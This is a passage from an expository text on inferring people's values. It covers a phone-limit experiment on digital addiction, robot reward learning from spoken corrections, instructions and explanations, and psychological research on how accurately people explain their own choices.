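*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. An app recorded how long each participant spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits for their apps, with changes to a limit taking effect only the next day. Separately, they offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

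Over twelve weeks, the option to set limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although nobody paid participants to set them. In the final weeks, 78% of those who had the option still had limits that would have reduced their original use. The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the first three weeks after the payment ended and 12 minutes lower in the next three, which suggests that use is habit-forming.

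The economists' model separates what people want in advance from what they want at the time. Let u(x) be the value a person places in advance on x hours of use. When the time comes, the person chooses as if those hours were worth u(x) + γx, where γ measures temptation. If γ is positive, they use their phone more than they would have chosen beforehand. The economists use the payment's effect to express γ in dollars. If $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes, about $2.68 an hour would cut it by an hour. The limits cut use by about 24 minutes in their first three weeks, the same effect as a price of about $1.09 an hour, which is the estimate of γ. Because use today also creates a habit that raises use later, the model implies that permanently removing temptation would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. In a June 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, the same economists put the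 share at about one third, still based on the 2020 experiment.

The normative assumption here is that people's advance preferences are their values, and the extra pull they feel at the time is temptation. The estimate also assumes that the limits remove all temptation. The economists call this conservative because γ would be larger if some temptation remained. An opponent could accept every measurement but assume instead that people's values show in what they enjoy at the time, and that their plans come from exaggerated guilt about screens. On that view, the limits took away 22 minutes a day of something people valued.

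Participants' answers mostly support the economists' reading. Both groups scored lower on a questionnaire about addiction and reported that their use was closer to their ideal. People with the option to set limits also became more likely to say that their phone made their life better. The combined effect on the survey measures was two to three times larger for participants who had initially shown more interest in restricting their use. But this support depends on the sincerity assumption, and the answers were not independent of the choices. In the survey, the economists asked people what limits they wanted, then immediately encouraged them to set those limits. They expect that the option alone would have had a smaller effect.

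The effects on reported happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. Allcott and colleagues could not estimate how a long period of lower use would itself affect people, who might gain peace of mind or miss contact with friends, so they do not offer a full analysis of welfare.

### Calibrating on facts

Another approach is to measure how accurate people's self-reports are when they can be checked, and apply the result to what they say about their values. The phone study checked participants' predictions of their own future use. Those without limits or payments underestimated it by about six minutes a day, or 4%. However, an accurate prediction of how long someone will spend on Facebook doesn't show that the time is worth spending.

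In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong proposes training a machine to detect lies about facts, then applying it to statements about values. This assumes that the two kinds of lying resemble each other, which is not obvious. Someone lying about a fact has reason to be nervous because the lie could be exposed, but nobody could check a statement about values against behaviour alone. Armstrong answers that people's own values feel to them like facts, which would explain why they still show the usual signs of lying when they misstate their values.

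Suppose the resemblance holds, and a detector catches 80% of lies while wrongly flagging 10% of honest statements. Suppose also that 15% of statements about values are lies, all of them false, and that 20% of honest statements are mistaken. Before screening, 68% of statements are correct. Among those the detector passes, about 96% are honest, but only 77% are correct. A perfect detector would raise the share of correct statements to only 80%, because it would still pass honest mistakes. Calibrating a detector on lies does not measure how often people are sincerely wrong about their values, so that rate must be estimated another way. Experiments on introspection suggest it can be high.

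A reader of Armstrong's post raised a different difficulty, which is that "I value animals" conveys very little, whereas "I value animals more than economic growth" would be informative. Every choice involves a tradeoff, but people can say they value something without mentioning what they would give up for it. Their statements can be compared with their choices only when both concern the same tradeoff.

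### When the sources fail together

In the three-source example, the observer could recover each source's accuracy because the sources' errors were independent. Suppose instead that a craving sometimes makes people both buy cake and tell their friends that they want it. Purchases are still right 70% of the time and remarks 80%, but because they now tend to be wrong together, they agree in 80% of cases instead of 62%. Diaries are still 90% accurate, and their errors remain independent of the other two. An observer who runs the same calculation will conclude that purchases are 82% accurate, remarks 97% and diaries 75%. Diaries are the most accurate source but appear to be the least accurate, because they disagree with two sources that tend to be wrong at the same time.

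With three sources, the data may not reveal this. Three yes-or-no readings can occur in eight patterns, but only seven of the frequencies are independent because all eight must add up to 100%. If the sources can err at different rates in the two groups, there are also seven unknowns: the size of one group and the three error rates in each group. A fourth source gives fifteen independent frequencies and nine unknowns, which makes it possible to notice that a model with independent errors doesn't fit. The impossible probabilities in the Twitter study were a sign of this kind of misfit.

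Adding more sources does not protect against a bias that affects all of them. The calculation finds whatever hidden division of people best explains why the readings correlate. It might separate people by whether they have a craving, or by whether they care about looking disciplined, rather than by whether they value cake. In 1919, some Chicago White Sox players tried to lose baseball games. A player who is trying to lose still turns up, appears to compete and tells reporters that he hopes to win. These signs all wrongly suggest that he wants to win, so an observer who assumed that they were right more often than not would have concluded the opposite of the truth.

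The best defence is to use sources that fail for different reasons. The phone limits had this advantage over a remark made while scrolling, because people set them a day ahead, when the pull of the next video could not directly affect the decision. But decisions made in advance have their own distortions, such as guilt or overestimating how pleasant an evening without a phone will be. Deciding which distortion matters less requires a view about what people value, which is what the sources were supposed to reveal.

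### When the sources part

Agreement rates also describe only the situations where they were measured. In ordinary life, people's choices, statements and regrets tend to agree. For example, someone who regrets a heavy dessert will probably complain about it and order something else next time. In an unfamiliar situation, their choices, statements and regrets can stop agreeing.

The phone study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and 88% of participants said that the pandemic had increased their phone use. The researchers asked them two questions about both 2019 and 2020. For 2020, participants wanted a smaller change in their phone use than for 2019, which suggests less trouble with self-control. But they also said their phones did less to make their lives better, which suggests more trouble. Both shifts were small, and the researchers concluded that the pandemic had no clear effect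 on self-control. Still, two measures that should rise and fall together moved in opposite directions when circumstances changed.

Larger changes could make the sources disagree completely. Suppose someone offers the woman a pill that would permanently remove her taste for cake. She has said for years that she wishes she didn't want cake, yet she refuses the pill. Everyone who has taken it reports no regrets, but it also removed the desire that might have caused them. Her earlier statements, her choice and the regret she could expect to feel support different conclusions about what she values. An observer may know from a thousand evenings how accurate each source is about cake, but her tastes didn't change on any of those evenings. Relying on that record here assumes that each source is still as accurate as before, and no amount of past agreement can establish that.

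## Learning from verbal corrections and explanations

Engineers who teach robots already treat speech as evidence of what people want. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee past an open laptop, and the woman watching says, "Stay away from the laptop." To behave well tomorrow at a different table, the robot has to use her sentence as evidence about her reward function rather than just obey it once.

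### A sentence as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats whatever a person does to guide a robot, from demonstrating a task to switching the robot off, as a choice from a set of options. When the person speaks, the options are all the sentences they might have said. A reward function scores behaviour, not sentences, so the method also needs a grounding function, which maps each sentence to the robot behaviours it describes. "Stay away from the laptop" maps to every route that keeps clear of the laptop, with each route counted as equally likely.

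The recipe assumes that people choose their sentences noisily rationally. Let R̄(c) be the average reward of the behaviours that sentence c describes. The probability that someone with reward function R says c is then

P(c | R) = exp(β · R̄(c)) / Σ exp(β · R̄(c′))

The sum covers every sentence c′ in the set, and β measures how reliably the speaker picks good ones, from choosing at random when β is zero to almost always choosing the best when β is very large. To learn from a sentence, the robot multiplies its prior probability for each reward function by the probability that someone with that reward function would have said it, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

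A small example with two features illustrates this. The mug can pass close to the laptop, a guest at the table, both or neither. The woman has demonstrated a route that avoids both, and the robot now considers three explanations equally likely: she wants the mug kept away from the laptop, the guest or both. Passing close to something she wants avoided loses 2 points. She can tell the robot to stay away from the laptop, the guest or both.

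"Stay away from the laptop" describes two routes, one of which passes close to the guest. If she cares only about the laptop, neither route loses any reward, so the average reward is 0. If she also cares about the guest, the route near the guest loses 2 points, so the average is −1. With β at about 1.39, each point of lost reward makes a sentence a quarter as likely.

| What she minds about | Chance she says "laptop" | Chance she says "guest" | Chance she says "both" | Robot's belief after hearing "laptop" |
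|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop only | 44% | 11% | 44% | 62% |
| Guest only | 11% | 44% | 44% | 15% |
| Both | 17% | 17% | 67% | 23% |

A listener who considered only the literal meaning would learn that she minds about the laptop, but not whether she minds about the guest. The recipe gives odds of eight to three for "laptop only" over "both", because someone who minded about both would probably have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic inference. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water." A robot could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still.

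The inference is only as good as the robot's guess about what else the woman considered saying. If it never occurred to her to say "both", the odds should be eight to five instead of eight to three. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can learn the wrong reward if it is wrong about a set of options it never observes.

The same method applies to verbal corrections. If the robot is already moving and the woman says "Further from the laptop," she implies that a similar route with more clearance would have a higher reward than the current one.

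### Instructions, descriptions and explanations

After a near miss, the woman might say "Go round the left side" or "I don't want coffee near the laptop." The first is an instruction telling the robot what to do, and the second is a description telling it what matters. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies when each is more useful. In its game, a guide knows how much each colour and pattern of mushroom is worth and advises someone who doesn't. An instruction to take the spotted red mushroom helps in a patch that contains one but is little use elsewhere, while saying that spots are worth one point helps in every patch. In simulations, instructions worked better when the listener had only the present patch to pick from, and descriptions did when the listener would go on to pick alone.

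People adapted their advice in the same way. In an experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists, who would visit one visible patch and then zero, one or three unseen ones. Participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions otherwise. Sumers and colleagues then tested how well programs could learn from the 2,772 pieces of advice. A program that took the advice literally earned an average of 0.79 points per choice in future patches. A program that took into account why the participant had chosen those words, and how many patches the participant had in mind, earned 0.94. Another program was given the true number of patches but earned slightly less, 0.93. The researchers took this as a sign that people don't speak exactly as the model predicts, even in a controlled game.

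Participants also often preferred true descriptions to exaggerated ones that would have led tourists to better mushrooms. This supports a sincerity assumption only to a limited extent, because the participants were reporting values that the researchers had supplied. They didn't have to work out what they themselves wanted.

In an explanation, a person says why one option was better than another. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred and which features had mattered. Their program treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, so it can create new comparisons without asking again. Suppose each mushroom has two features, and someone prefers one with values (0, 1) to one with values (10, 2) because of the first feature. The program swaps the second values and infers that the person would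 also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1).

Peng and colleagues tested this with 36 people, divided equally among three kinds of question. Each person answered 30 questions about mushrooms with six features. Programs that learned from choices, feature comparisons and explanations together needed fewer examples than those that learned from choices alone, particularly when few of the features mattered. Participants who gave explanations did not take significantly longer than those who only chose. As in the earlier game, the researchers told participants what to value.

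Treating silence as evidence has risks. The woman might prefer a lemon tart to a cheesecake "because it's lighter" and not mention nuts, since neither dessert contains any. If she is allergic, a program that concluded that nuts never matter to her could make her ill. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only values that appear in the two options, so the program would learn nothing about nuts from this choice.

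Explanations can also separate features that always occur together. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for a simulated robot on comparisons in which it was always better to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour, so the choices alone could not show whether size or colour mattered. The researchers added the reason "the cube is larger." Their program represents each reason and each movement of the robot as a vector. It splits the movement's vector into a part parallel to the reason's vector and a part perpendicular to it, then trains the reward model so that the parallel part accounts for the preference.

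The researchers then swapped the colours. In a version with two tasks, the model trained without reasons identified the better movement in 60% of picking comparisons and 82% of placing comparisons. With reasons, these figures rose to 82% and 94%. In a version with four tasks, however, the model trained with reasons did slightly worse at pulling, at 86% compared with 91%. The researchers also generated all the reasons themselves, so every reason was true. Someone who was drawn to red cubes but sincerely believed they were choosing by size would lead the program to the wrong feature.

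### Demonstrations and instructions together

A demonstration shows how someone wants a task done, but not which parts of it matter to them. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use instructions to help identify those parts. Their robot carries a mug across a table near a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each moment, twelve for the position and orientation of the robot's hand and seven for the locations of the person, the laptop and the table. With only a few demonstrations, a program can easily mistake a coincidence for a preference. If the mug happened to pass far from the person each time the demonstrator avoided the laptop, the program may infer that she was avoiding the person.

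To prevent this, a large language model reads the instruction and creates a mask by marking each of the nineteen numbers as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop," it should mark only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant. The program then trains a reward model with two penalties. The first, standard in inverse reinforcement learning, is high when a noisily rational person with that reward would be unlikely to give the demonstrations. The second, the masking loss, is high when numbers marked irrelevant affect the reward.

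The program calculates the masking loss by adding random noise to one number at a time and measuring how much the predicted reward changes. Each test adds (1 − m) × |new reward − old reward| to the loss, where m is 1 if the number is relevant and 0 if it is irrelevant. Suppose the instruction is about the laptop, and shifting the person's position changes the predicted reward from 3.0 to 2.6. This adds 0.4 to the loss, whereas the same change caused by shifting the laptop adds nothing. Training gradually makes the reward model ignore where the person is.

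A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but any mistake in the mask would then remove information the program needs. Because the masking loss is only a penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh it. In the experiments, setting numbers to zero worked poorly with masks from the language model, while the masking loss still worked well.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated people who might care about five things: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. For each of these, a simulated person wanted more, wanted less or didn't care. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 combinations, excluding the one in which nothing matters. The researchers scored each method by how often the reward it learned ranked the better of two new movements higher. They report that Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier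 methods that learned from language and demonstrations, while using up to 4.7 times less data.

The same system uses demonstrations to interpret vague instructions. If the demonstrator says only "Stay away," a language model compares her route with the shortest path between the same two points. If her route bends away from the laptop, the model rewrites the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop." In tests with six simple preferences, the model's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Of the numbers the model marked as relevant, 53% were relevant when it worked from the vague instructions, 71% when it worked from the rewritten ones, and 79% when the instructions were clear from the start.

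Two experts also guided a real robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The movements that Masked IRL selected had 44.8% less regret than those selected by an earlier method, or 59.4% less when the researchers supplied perfect masks.

The rewriting step assumes that the demonstrator bends her route on purpose. If she was trying to keep the mug away from the guest and her elbow slipped, the mug might have swung away from the laptop instead. The language model would then complete her sentence with the wrong object.

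### The planner is fixed in advance

All of these methods assume that people are noisily rational, whether they are choosing sentences, comparing mushrooms or guiding a robot arm. The methods therefore fix the planner, apart from its noise level, before the person says or does anything. This leaves ordinary reward ambiguity, which language reduces very well. For example, "Stay away from the laptop" separates two features that a demonstration had left together, much as moving the walls did in Amin and Singh's maze.

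Behavioural non-identifiability remains, because β and the reward always appear multiplied together in Jeon and colleagues' formula, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. The words of the woman who wants to protect her laptop could equally come from a woman who wants coffee all over it and tends to pick the sentence that serves her worst. The robot can rule out the second woman only because its designers make the normative assumption that β is positive.

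The assumption also causes trouble in much more ordinary cases. Suppose the woman with the cake tells a system like Masked IRL "Keep the cake away from me," then reaches for the cake every evening. The mask correctly marks the cake's position as relevant, but not whether being close to it is good or bad. The system learns that from what people do after giving such an instruction, because it is trained mainly to find the reward that makes their movements most probable. If people who say this usually reach for the cake, it will learn that the sentence means they want it. If it has learned the ordinary meaning of "away" from people who act as they speak, it will have to treat her reaching as noise, even though she does it every evening. The system cannot represent a woman who means what she says and regularly fails to act on it.

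The experiments don't test the assumption that people mostly do what they want, because the researchers chose the preferences and either simulated people who held them or asked experts to demonstrate them. The assumption is reasonable for carrying a mug, but in the cake example the observer is trying to find out whether the person is doing what they want. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with the wrong model of a person may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

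### "I did that by mistake"

When people correct a robot, they tell it something about their reward function, and when they correct themselves, they may also tell it something about their planner. Suppose the woman is guiding the arm, the mug passes close to the laptop, and she says "I did that by mistake." Jeon and colleagues' recipe would have to map this sentence to robot behaviours, and the closest match is every route except the one she took. The robot would learn that other routes are better, but not how she tends to go wrong.

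*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to learning about the planner. The system gives each feature its own β, which represents how carefully the demonstrator attends to that feature. The probability of a demonstration depends on each feature's β multiplied by its weight in the reward function. If demonstrations show that this product is 1 for the laptop, the woman might care a little and pay attention (a weight of 1 and a β of 1), or care a lot but be distracted (a weight of 5 and a β of 0.2). The model predicts the same demonstrations in both cases, but a robot that never gets distracted should keep much further from the laptop in the second.

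To tell these apart, the program looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, which suggests the demonstrator was not controlling them. It then tells her, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. It assumes she attended closely to the laptop in the new demonstrations and hardly at all in the earlier ones. If she now keeps the mug well clear of the laptop every time, the earlier variation probably came from inattention.

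Merker and colleagues tested this way of asking with twelve people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale. When it asked without guidance or first showed what it had learned so far, the learned reward worsened by 0.018 and 0.016, respectively. The differences are small, and the conditions were favourable because the researchers told participants all four goals in advance and the robot always named the right feature.

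This separates not caring from not paying attention, which a single β cannot do. But the person still answers with movements rather than by saying what went wrong. The program also requires every β to be zero or more, so it cannot represent someone who regularly acts against her own wishes. And it assumes that what people do when asked to pay attention shows what they value. That is plausible for a mug of coffee but less so for cake, since a woman asked to think about her health may skip dessert to please whoever asked.

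To learn from "I did that by mistake," a system would need to represent both explanations of the close pass, that she doesn't mind about the laptop and that she minds but slipped. It would also need to know how often people say this in each case. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and people say it after 60% of slips but only 5% of deliberate close passes. Hearing her say it would then raise the probability of a slip from 50% to about 92%. Researchers could measure such rates in a game where they set the goals, as in the mushroom studies. They would then have to assume that the same rates hold when people pursue their own goals, which is another sincerity assumption.

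The robot would also need to know what kind of mistake the woman made. If her hand slipped, the robot should discount that one demonstration. If she misjudges distances, her remark teaches the robot something lasting about her planner. She will make the same mistake at every table, so the robot should also reinterpret demonstrations she has never commented on. None of the systems that Jeon, Sumers, Peng, Merker, the two Hwangs and their colleagues describe uses admissions of error in this way.

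Even if a system learned from people's verbal corrections, people would report some of their mistakes far more often than others. People notice when their hand slips, but a woman who misjudges distances may believe that the mug stayed well clear of the laptop, and so have no mistake to report.

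## How accurately people explain their own choices

A woman who says "I only ate it because I was tired" is saying what caused her choice. Before using her explanation as evidence about what she values, a listener needs to know how often people are right about such causes. Psychologists have found that people can be sincere, confident and wrong about why they chose something. They have also found that people know more about their reasons for some kinds of choice than most experts expected.

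### Plausible reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own choices. In one study, 52 passersby compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

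In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. In a film-rating experiment, the noise of a power saw outside the room had no detectable effect on students' ratings, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of them.

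Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, using theories that most people in their culture share, rather than by remembering what happened in their minds. If so, an outsider should be able to explain someone's choice as well as that person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking people to read a job applicant's file and rate her. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each detail had affected their ratings, while observers who had not read the file guessed the effects from a short summary.

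The researchers used correlations to compare the readers' reports and the observers' guesses with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the correlation was 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the observers. The readers were much less accurate about how much they liked her (−0.31), how sympathetic they thought she would be (0.14) and how flexible (0.11), and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

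These studies are weaker evidence about everyday explanations than they first appear. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that such pressures undermine the data, and that similar answers from participants and observers are poor evidence that participants lack access to their own thinking. Two people can reach the same correct answer by different routes. The study of the job applicant also compared average reports with average effects, which could hide what individual readers knew about themselves.

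### Defending a choice one did not make

Nearly thirty years later, in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that everyone cited the 1977 article but no research programme had continued its work. By then they had developed a method for catching individuals giving a false explanation. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, in some trials, asked for the reasons for the choice. In three of the fifteen trials, however, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

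Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Some of the explanations could only have been about the face the participant hadn't chosen, such as praising dark hair after choosing a blonde woman. Others must have been about the original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn.

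Independent raters found that explanations of swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real ones. People also did not laugh more when explaining a swapped choice, as they might have if they were nervous. Armstrong's proposed lie detector would probably not have flagged these false explanations, because the people giving them believed them.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that invented explanations are the norm and that special evidence is needed to accept one as truthful. Their results show that a listener cannot use confidence or detail to tell invented explanations from truthful ones. But the results don't show how often ordinary explanations are false, because they come from trials in which people were given an option they hadn't chosen, which rarely happens outside the laboratory.

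The same method works on moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that the government should be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip came away and exposed the opposite statement, that such monitoring should be permitted, next to the rating they had already given. They then read aloud and explained their answers to three statements, two of which had been reversed.

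Most participants (69%) missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their rating had been extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they were given something they didn't choose, in various domains. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite error too, in which people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted because they had reached it through an incorrect movement.

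### Comparing reported weights with choices

The strongest evidence that people can explain their own choices accurately comes from choices between options that differ in several ways. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked Americans to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. Each option came with a table of nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

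The researchers estimated a second set of weights from the choices alone. In the simplest model, a person multiplies each attribute by its weight, adds up the results and tends to choose the option with the higher total. Suppose a renter's weights are 0.6 for size, 0.2 for kitchen quality and −0.4 for traffic, with every attribute scaled from 0 to 1. A home that scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 is worth 0.30 + 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.40 to her. One that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 is worth 0.54 + 0.06 − 0.24 = 0.36, so she will tend to choose the first. A computer can search for the weights that best predict her 100 choices. If it finds 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, and she reports 0.7, 0.1 and −0.3, the correlation between the two sets is 0.97.

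Many people take shortcuts, so the researchers also fitted models in which a person considers only one attribute, gives equal weight to every attribute they consider, or notes which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. These shortcuts can be combined, and participants reported which ones they had used. To test whether participants knew more than an outsider could, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for accurately describing how that person had chosen.

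| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| Participants who correctly reported all their shortcuts | 35% | 36% | 47% |

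About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded. Participants were also more accurate than the paid observers, so they passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set. They were much less accurate about their shortcuts, though they still scored well above the 17% expected from guessing.

The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. Their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, about half the true figure, and none predicted more than 0.80. But they accurately predicted how many people would report their shortcuts correctly.

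Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues could not find out why. Neither reasoning ability nor experience with such choices predicted accuracy. People's answers to questionnaires about their self-insight didn't predict it either, so a listener can't identify reliable speakers by asking people how well they know themselves.

### Why the results differ

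Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that few people would think of, such as where a pair of stockings lay on a table. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants had just seen listed by name a hundred times. They acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that aren't listed for them, and that in choices involving other people they may prefer not to know what influenced them.

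*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study did not test introspection about deciding. A shopper might accurately describe how she compared the stockings and settled on the last pair without knowing that its position had influenced her. On this view, critics have confused the process of deciding with its causes. The distinction helps defend introspection, but it is less useful to a friend who hears "I only ate it because I was tired" and wants to know whether tiredness was the cause.

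Advance warning may help explain the difference. At the start, Morris and colleagues told the people choosing homes to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people might do better if a researcher alerted them beforehand. Delay does not explain the difference, since Nisbett and Wilson usually asked their questions within seconds or minutes. They expected reports to become less accurate and more stereotyped as time passed.

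In the choice-blindness experiments, the researchers also gave people false evidence about what they had chosen, which no one did to the people choosing homes. Someone holding a photograph they believe they chose will naturally look at it for reasons. Their mistake is partly about what they chose, and the false explanation follows from that mistake.

Observers did so well in the job-applicant study partly because most people agree about what makes someone look intelligent. People differ much more in what they want from a home, and an observer can't work out from general knowledge whether a particular renter cares more about the kitchen or the traffic. It makes sense that private knowledge gave people a bigger advantage when the choice was about homes.

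A recent student thesis by Farber (2026) fits less well with this explanation. It gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, and asked them to rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that mattered most in their choices, while random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. People may know less about why they choose foods than about why they would choose a home to rent. But 27 choices provide little data for estimating how much each of nine attributes mattered, and errors in those estimates would make people look less self-aware than they are.

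### Correct about the cause, silent about the value

All these experiments compare what people say about the causes of their choices with a measurement of those causes, but none measures whether a cause is a value or a bias. Suppose the woman with the cake chooses between a hundred pairs of desserts, the fitted weight for sweetness is 0.8, and she reports a weight of 0.8. Her report is perfectly accurate whether she loves sweet things and is right to choose them, or wishes to avoid them and keeps giving in, because sweetness affects her choices by the same amount in both cases.

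Morris and colleagues describe the weight on an attribute as how much a person values it. Their data don't require that reading, because a person with the opposite weights who tended to choose the option with the lower total would make the same choices. The researchers exclude this possibility by fitting only models in which people tend to choose the option with the higher total. Everyone would make that assumption about someone renting a home, but it is harder to justify for someone deciding whether to eat a slice of cake in the evening.

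Researchers could test whether tiredness made the woman eat cake by keeping her up late on randomly chosen nights. If she ate more cake on those nights, her explanation would have support. But she also said she "only" ate it because she was tired, which implies that it was a lapse. Tiredness might instead make cake more comforting, in which case eating it could be a sensible response to a hard day. The experiment could not distinguish between these interpretations, because she would eat the same amount in either case.

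People can also be wrong about why they made a choice but still know what they value. A shopper who says she chose the rightmost stockings for their knit is wrong about her reason, since every pair had the same knit. She may still care about knit and be willing to pay more for a better one. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. Their doubts apply much more to explanations such as "I ate the cake because I was tired" than to evaluations such as "I love cake."

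When people accurately report what caused their choices, their reports can still reduce ordinary reward ambiguity, as the stated reasons did in the experiment with coloured cubes. The evidence from homes and films suggests that people can often give such reasons when the features are easy to see. But the observer has to assume that the features that influence people's choices are the ones they value.

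### When asking creates the preference

So far, this section has treated reports as accurate or inaccurate descriptions of something that existed before anyone asked. Another view is that people often form a preference while answering. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which are more basic. In some choice-blindness studies, people's preferences shifted after the swap, which supports the idea that preferences form late. Taya and colleagues note that people come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds, and Vogel and colleagues found that wrongly rejecting an outcome also changed later preferences.

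Putting reasons into words can change people's judgements. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate several strawberry jams. The ratings of students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than those of students who only tasted and rated. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons draws attention to the wrong features. It may be easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to say what is good about its flavour, so people who look for reasons may give lumpiness too much weight.

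Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for someone's taste in jam. A student who talks herself into liking a jam that experts dislike, and then enjoys it for years, has not obviously made a mistake. The study shows that asking people for reasons changes what they say they like, but to decide which answer is better, we also have to decide whose standard to use.

If people construct their answers, consistent answers are weaker evidence that a preference was there all along. *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020), a lecture for economics students, covers Nisbett and Wilson's work alongside "coherent arbitrariness", the finding that an arbitrary number can influence the first price people put on something, and that their other prices are then sensible relative to the first. A woman who happened to say on Monday that she wanted less cake might give matching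 answers all week because she remembered Monday's.

Hall and colleagues ask whether an opinion is real if the person who holds it will defend the opposite a few minutes later. They are reluctant to say that it isn't, because this would mean that half the Swedish population had no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day. They suggest that the results may partly reflect reasonable openness. Someone who sees good arguments on both sides of a question can sincerely argue for either.

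This suggests why a constructed preference may still deserve weight. Suppose the woman has never considered whether she wants cake in the house. When asked, she thinks about how much she enjoys it, how she feels the next morning and what she would serve to guests, and decides that she would rather not keep any. She had no earlier answer to report, but the things she considered already mattered to her. A friend has more reason to follow this answer than a view she defends only because a slip of paper has changed the question, since she has weighed the considerations on both sides. The friend would have even more reason to follow it if she reached the same answer when first asked what she would miss.

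The jam study suggests a limit to this defence. People who think carefully in words may give too much weight to whatever is easiest to say. The woman can easily explain that cake is bad for her teeth, but may find it much harder to say what the evening slice adds to her day.

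## When people call their own choices mistakes

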